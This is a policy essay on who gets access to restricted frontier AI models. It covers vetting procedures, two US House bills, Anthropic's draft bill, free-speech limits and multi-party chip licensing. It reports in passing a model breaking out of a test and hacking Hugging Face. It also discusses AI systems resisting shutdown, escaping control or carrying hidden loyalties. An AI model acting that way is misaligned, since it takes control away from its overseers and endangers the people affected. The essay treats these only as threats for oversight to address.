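| UK and EU cloud rules | The cost and difficulty of leaving a cloud | The queue for chips at the next one |
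| Nondiscrimination | A cloud favouring its own AI lab | High prices for everyone, unless a regulator limits them |
| Structural separation | The motive to favour a lab the cloud owns | A preference for the largest customers; concentration in chipmaking |
| Public compute | Researchers and small firms that clouds serve last | Frontier-scale training; dependence on Nvidia and US export licences |
| Open-weight models | A developer's power to refuse or cut off a customer | The need for chips; the head start of vetted partners |

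## How could vetting be run without favouring insiders?

Cloud rules, public data centres and open-weight models can all widen access to AI, but none of them determines who gets a restricted model first. If some models are too dangerous for immediate general release, somebody has to choose the early users. A fair process would resemble ordinary licensing, in which applicants can read the rules, get an answer by a known date and challenge a refusal. Anthropic's programme has some of these features, but the US government's partner list has almost none. The main bills before Congress wouldn't change that, because they mostly protect developers from the government and do little for rejected applicants.

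### Eight working rules

The table turns eight common safeguards into rules that a gatekeeper could apply. The time limits are illustrations.

| Safeguard | Working rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anyone can read what evidence each tier of access requires | Insiders know the rules and outsiders have to guess |
| Deadlines | Applicants get a decision within two weeks | Officials can refuse someone by doing nothing |
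| Written reasons | A refusal names the criterion the applicant failed | Applicants can't fix a problem they don't know about |
| Appeal | People who took no part in the first decision hear the case | Gatekeepers judge their own mistakes |
| Automatic expiry | A restriction ends after 90 days unless the gatekeeper shows that it is still needed | Restrictions outlast their reasons |
| Disclosure | A public register lists partners, with a delay where naming them at once would be dangerous | Nobody can detect favouritism |
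| Conflict-of-interest rules | Reviewers step aside if they have ties to the applicant or its competitors | Reviewers can help their friends |
| Independent selection | The body that chooses neither sells the model nor competes for it | Sellers and rivals gain from keeping others out |

In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. If officials had to publish their criteria, they would have to decide what they want before refusing anyone.

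There also needs to be a consequence when officials miss a deadline. Under one of the House bills, a company's petition counts as refused if officials don't answer it in time, so they can refuse it by doing nothing. But automatically approving late petitions would be reckless for a model that can hack. It would be safer to pass late cases to a senior reviewer and publish how many there are.

Partners' approvals should expire, as should restrictions on models. Otherwise the first organisations approved never have to meet the standard that newcomers face. The 2006 credit-rating reform made this mistake on a small scale by excusing established agencies from one of the new requirements.

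Independent selection is the hardest rule to follow. It excludes the AI companies, the cloud companies that host their models, and the security firms that use them. No US agency clearly meets it either. The National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, but it also uses them, and the Commerce Department both restricts American AI exports and promotes them. A new body could hire experts from the industry if they gave up their financial ties to it. Every developer could pay the body a fee that didn't depend on how many applicants it approved.

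The developer would still need to be able to suspend a dangerous user immediately, provided it then sent its evidence to the independent body. But a law would have to limit refusals to security grounds. Otherwise the developer could, for commercial reasons, turn away a customer the body had approved.

If 200,000 organisations applied and each application took three hours to review, the work would occupy about 350 full-time staff for a year. A government, or the leading AI companies together, could afford to pay them, but the work is far more than a small White House committee could handle.

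### One application from a small security company

A five-person company that is eight months old might want to use a restricted model for authorised break-in tests of hospitals' computer networks. Under Anthropic's current rules, a security firm without an accreditation or similar credentials must have been registered for at least a year, so without those credentials this company would have to wait four months. At the recent pace, Anthropic would release one or two new Mythos models in that time.

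The independent body in this example has no minimum age. It accepts other evidence from young firms, such as a period of supervised use.

| Day | What happens | What the company learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company applies with identity documents, its testers' certificates and written permission from two hospitals | All the criteria, before it applies | How reviewers spot forged documents |
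| 2 | The body confirms that the application is complete | The date by which it will get a decision | Nothing |
| 12 | The body refuses, because a former contractor still has an administrator account and reviewers doubt one of the client references | Both reasons, and what would fix them | The intelligence report behind the doubt |
| 15 | The company closes the account, sends a new reference and appeals | Who sits on the appeal panel | Nothing |
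| 25 | The panel approves six months of supervised use on the two hospitals' systems | The conditions and the expiry date | What activity triggers an alarm |
| 115 | The company's name appears on the public register | Nothing new | Which hospitals it tests |

The company needs to know what documents to send, how to secure its laptops and whom to contact. It can be told this without learning how the government tests a model's hacking abilities or where the classified threshold lies. Keeping those secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model to score just below the threshold.

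A secret intelligence report is hard to handle fairly because the company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. A summary is enough when the company can supply another reference. When a summary would expose a source, a lawyer with security clearance could see the report and argue the company's case, as "special advocates" do in some British immigration and terrorism cases. This is a poor substitute for an open hearing, because the advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the client, but it is better than letting the evidence go unquestioned.

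Even this fairly quick process takes 25 days. If a new Mythos model comes out every 75 days, that is a third of the time before the next one. Approval should therefore apply to the company and carry over to new models at the same tier, so that the company loses 25 days once instead of with every release.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous model. They were introduced on 23 July 2026, and neither is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to two committees that day, and listed no further action by early September.

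The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with building a weapon.

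In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order at once. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that it was justified. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings.

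These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June. But the developer generally couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, which could take 45 days. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. A government could therefore impose several short shutdowns without a judge deciding whether they were reasonable. Letting a court review a provisional order after a week would reduce that risk and still allow the government to act immediately.

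The bill would also stop federal officials from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June shutdown, because the commerce secretary's letter cited foreign military intelligence services. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limits didn't apply.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu, is aimed mainly at AI systems that escape human control. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally killing at least ten people. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Lieu introduced the bill days after an unreleased OpenAI model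 and another of the company's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and officials would have five days to answer. If they didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and it would have no expiry date. A shutdown may need to last until engineers have fixed the system, but the law could still require officials to justify it every few months.

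Neither bill sets rules for choosing early users, and both could make that gap worse. An order under the *FRONTIER Act* could restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", so the secretary could in effect create a list of approved users. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let officials order a company to suspend a particular user they considered a risk. Both bills would give the developer a way to ask the government to reconsider, but they create no such procedure for users who lose access. Congress could fix this by giving those users the same right to reasons and a hearing.

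### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has been promoting a different approach in a draft bill that it has shown to members of Congress. Politico published details of the bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

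That threshold is close to the one in the House bill. The main difference is that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), from the newsletter BagheeraAltered.

| | *FRONTIER Act* | *AI Kill Switch Act* | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Federal judge |
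| When | Before or after harm | After an incident | Before or after harm |
| What the developer can do | Ask for a hearing, then go to court | Ask for reconsideration, or go to court | Oppose the government in court before the model is halted |
| Status | In House committees | Introduced in the House | Leaked draft, under revision |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the House bill and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The second point is plausible, because in June the government shut down two models with a letter. If attackers are already using a model, even a few days spent persuading a judge could be harmful. But requiring a judge's approval helps protect companies from an administration that wants to punish them, and Anthropic has reason to worry about that.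 A law could let officials act immediately but require them to persuade a judge within a week.

Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay the outside evaluators who test their models as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator would still want the company to hire it again. The *FRONTIER Act* has the same weakness, since developers would choose their own evaluators, but the bill does more to offset the problem. Evaluators would need a government licence and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and report where their money came from. Congress's auditors would check each year whether they really were independent. But the bill would also protect licensed evaluators from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would give them less reason to be careful.

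After angry criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that would override some state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company admitted that the wording wasn't precise enough. The House bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in some areas, including safety audits and incident reports. A Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models would do the same, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If federal law overrides state laws, mistakes in it will matter more because states won't be able to fill the gaps.

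### Could Congress overrule a decision?

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Its proposal would require disclosure and access to the courts whatever legal authority the government used, so officials couldn't avoid the rules by switching to export controls. It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction.

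If the president supported a restriction, Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to override it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by itself, so both have to pass a measure, which the president can veto. Automatic expiry is an easier check, because the administration has to justify the restriction again and Congress doesn't have to assemble a majority. Congress could go further and let long restrictions continue only if it voted for them.

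### Dario Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company that developed a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

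Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The criticism has some merit, because resident evaluators would burden a start-up more than Anthropic, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its own competitors.

But if AI-assisted research makes early leads grow, the compulsory waiting period would set the leader back most and give its rivals time to catch up. A power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which has already had two models taken off the market. Whether the plan protected the leading companies would depend on details such as who paid for the testing and whether smaller developers had to do it too. The *FRONTIER Act* would require ongoing outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

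### Legal limits on approval rules

An agency would probably need a new law before it could run a lasting approval system for models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, base this partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise very important regulations. They also worry that agencies usually write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June executive order a workable basis for regulation but criticises it for leaving the process voluntary.

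Free speech is the other main obstacle. The First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies, so a security firm couldn't use it against Anthropic if Anthropic alone had turned the firm down. But a developer could use it against the government if officials blocked the release of a model. US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means requiring permission before someone can speak or publish.

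It isn't clear whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with it, but not the weights. There is little precedent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged US export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court treated the software as speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but its ruling isn't binding on other courts. Model weights look more like the second kind, since nobody can follow an argument by reading billions of numbers. Still, a developer who publishes weights for other researchers to study might have a stronger free-speech claim than one who sells access to a model.

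If releasing a model counts as speech, the government could still require approval, but only with strict procedures. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, gave the censor a short, fixed time to either allow a film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film should be banned. The court also had to rule quickly. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a city's permit system for newspaper racks because it gave the mayor too much discretion. Deadlines, clear criteria and access to a judge are therefore constitutional requirements as well as good practice, at least for speech.

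Mark and Scher expect that approval rules would probably survive a free-speech challenge, even if models had some protection. A rule that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. That seems wise, because Congress would not have to guess how the courts will rule.

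By this standard, Anthropic's draft is the safest of the three bills because the government would go to court first. The *FRONTIER Act* is less safe because the developer would have to bring the case and might wait 45 days to do so, although the bill allows some constitutional challenges sooner.

Rejected users have less legal protection. The Constitution guarantees a fair procedure mainly to people who stand to lose something they already have a right to. A law under which officials "may" approve suitable applicants would probably create no such right. If the law instead provided that officials "shall" approve anyone who met the criteria, it might create one, and a small security company that was turned down could then get a hearing.

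### Sharing dangerous abilities among several holders

A fair procedure for choosing members doesn't determine how large the group should be. To make AI-enabled coups less likely, Forethought recommends sharing powerful abilities with several groups that can watch one another, and sharing some abilities much more widely than others.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Hacking | First, those who secure critical systems; later, more people |
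| Military research and weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and business strategy | Usually everyone; otherwise at least all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

This partly supports Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to defenders first. But Forethought also wants several parties to check that defenders fix the flaws they find, and Anthropic currently does most of the monitoring of Mythos users itself.

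Sharing access with more organisations also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, and that these chances are independent. The annual chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 12 organisations, 18% with 200, and 48% with 650. Better security at each organisation would lower all these figures, and the developer could cut off a compromised account, but a larger group would still be harder to protect.

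The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because preventing a coup doesn't require hundreds of partners. Five independent holders who distrust one another, such as two rival companies, a legislature, a court-appointed auditor and an allied government, might provide most of the protection, and more than two hundred companies that all depend on the same developer, since one decision could cut them all off. Fair competition does need a larger group, because an auditor's access doesn't help a security firm compete. A gatekeeper could therefore limit the most dangerous abilities to a small, varied group and admit many more companies to the tiers where a leak would do less harm.

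Forethought also recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, that governments not use AI for partisan purposes, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers would have to build these rules into their models, and outside auditors would check for hidden loyalties. A leader who wanted to seize power might scrap the rules, but doing so could alert other people in time to resist.

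Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers. If one company's systems had a hidden loyalty or a serious flaw, another company's systems might detect it or keep working. Using several suppliers costs more, and it helps only if their systems are really different, because two systems built on the same model could share a flaw. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, which leaves fewer American developers that could provide this check.

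### Chips as a means of control

Governments could also regulate the chips instead of the models. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies make the best ones. Girish Sastry and colleagues made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but they also warned that controlling compute could threaten privacy and centralise power. For example, an agency with the power to stop dangerous training runs could use it against a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

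One way to limit the danger is to require approval from several parties. A chip could be built to run at full speed only with a valid digital licence. The licence would expire every few months, and the chip would accept a new one only if enough keyholders had signed it. The keyholders might be the chip company, the buyer's government, the US government, an international body and a court.

With five keyholders, the number of signatures required for a licence determines who has power. If k of n keyholders must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block the licence by refusing to sign.

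| Signatures required out of five | Fewest keyholders who can approve | Fewest who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If chips needed signatures from all five keyholders to keep running, any one keyholder could shut down every chip by doing nothing. Requiring only three signatures avoids that, though three governments could still act together against everyone else. Alternatively, chips could keep running unless three keyholders signed an order to stop them. Inaction would then favour the chips' owners, but a dangerous project might also keep going for longer.

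Shared keys already protect some important systems. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, needs at least three of seven trusted outsiders to attend before it can use the master key at either of its two secure sites. Intel has used a simpler form of chip licence, selling server processors with extra features that customers could pay to unlock, but Intel alone decided whether to unlock them. No AI chip on general sale appears to need several parties' approval to run, and the idea is still limited to research papers and early prototypes.

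Chips are also harder to secure than a key in a guarded room, because their owners could spend years trying to break the lock. Existing chips wouldn't have a lock, but if all new chips had one and supply kept growing at its recent pace, the old chips would provide only about a sixteenth of the world's computing power after three years.

The chip's designer would still hold much of the power. Nvidia could build in a hidden way to bypass the lock, or a government could order it to. The other keyholders would therefore need to inspect both the design and a sample of finished chips before they could rely on their own keys.
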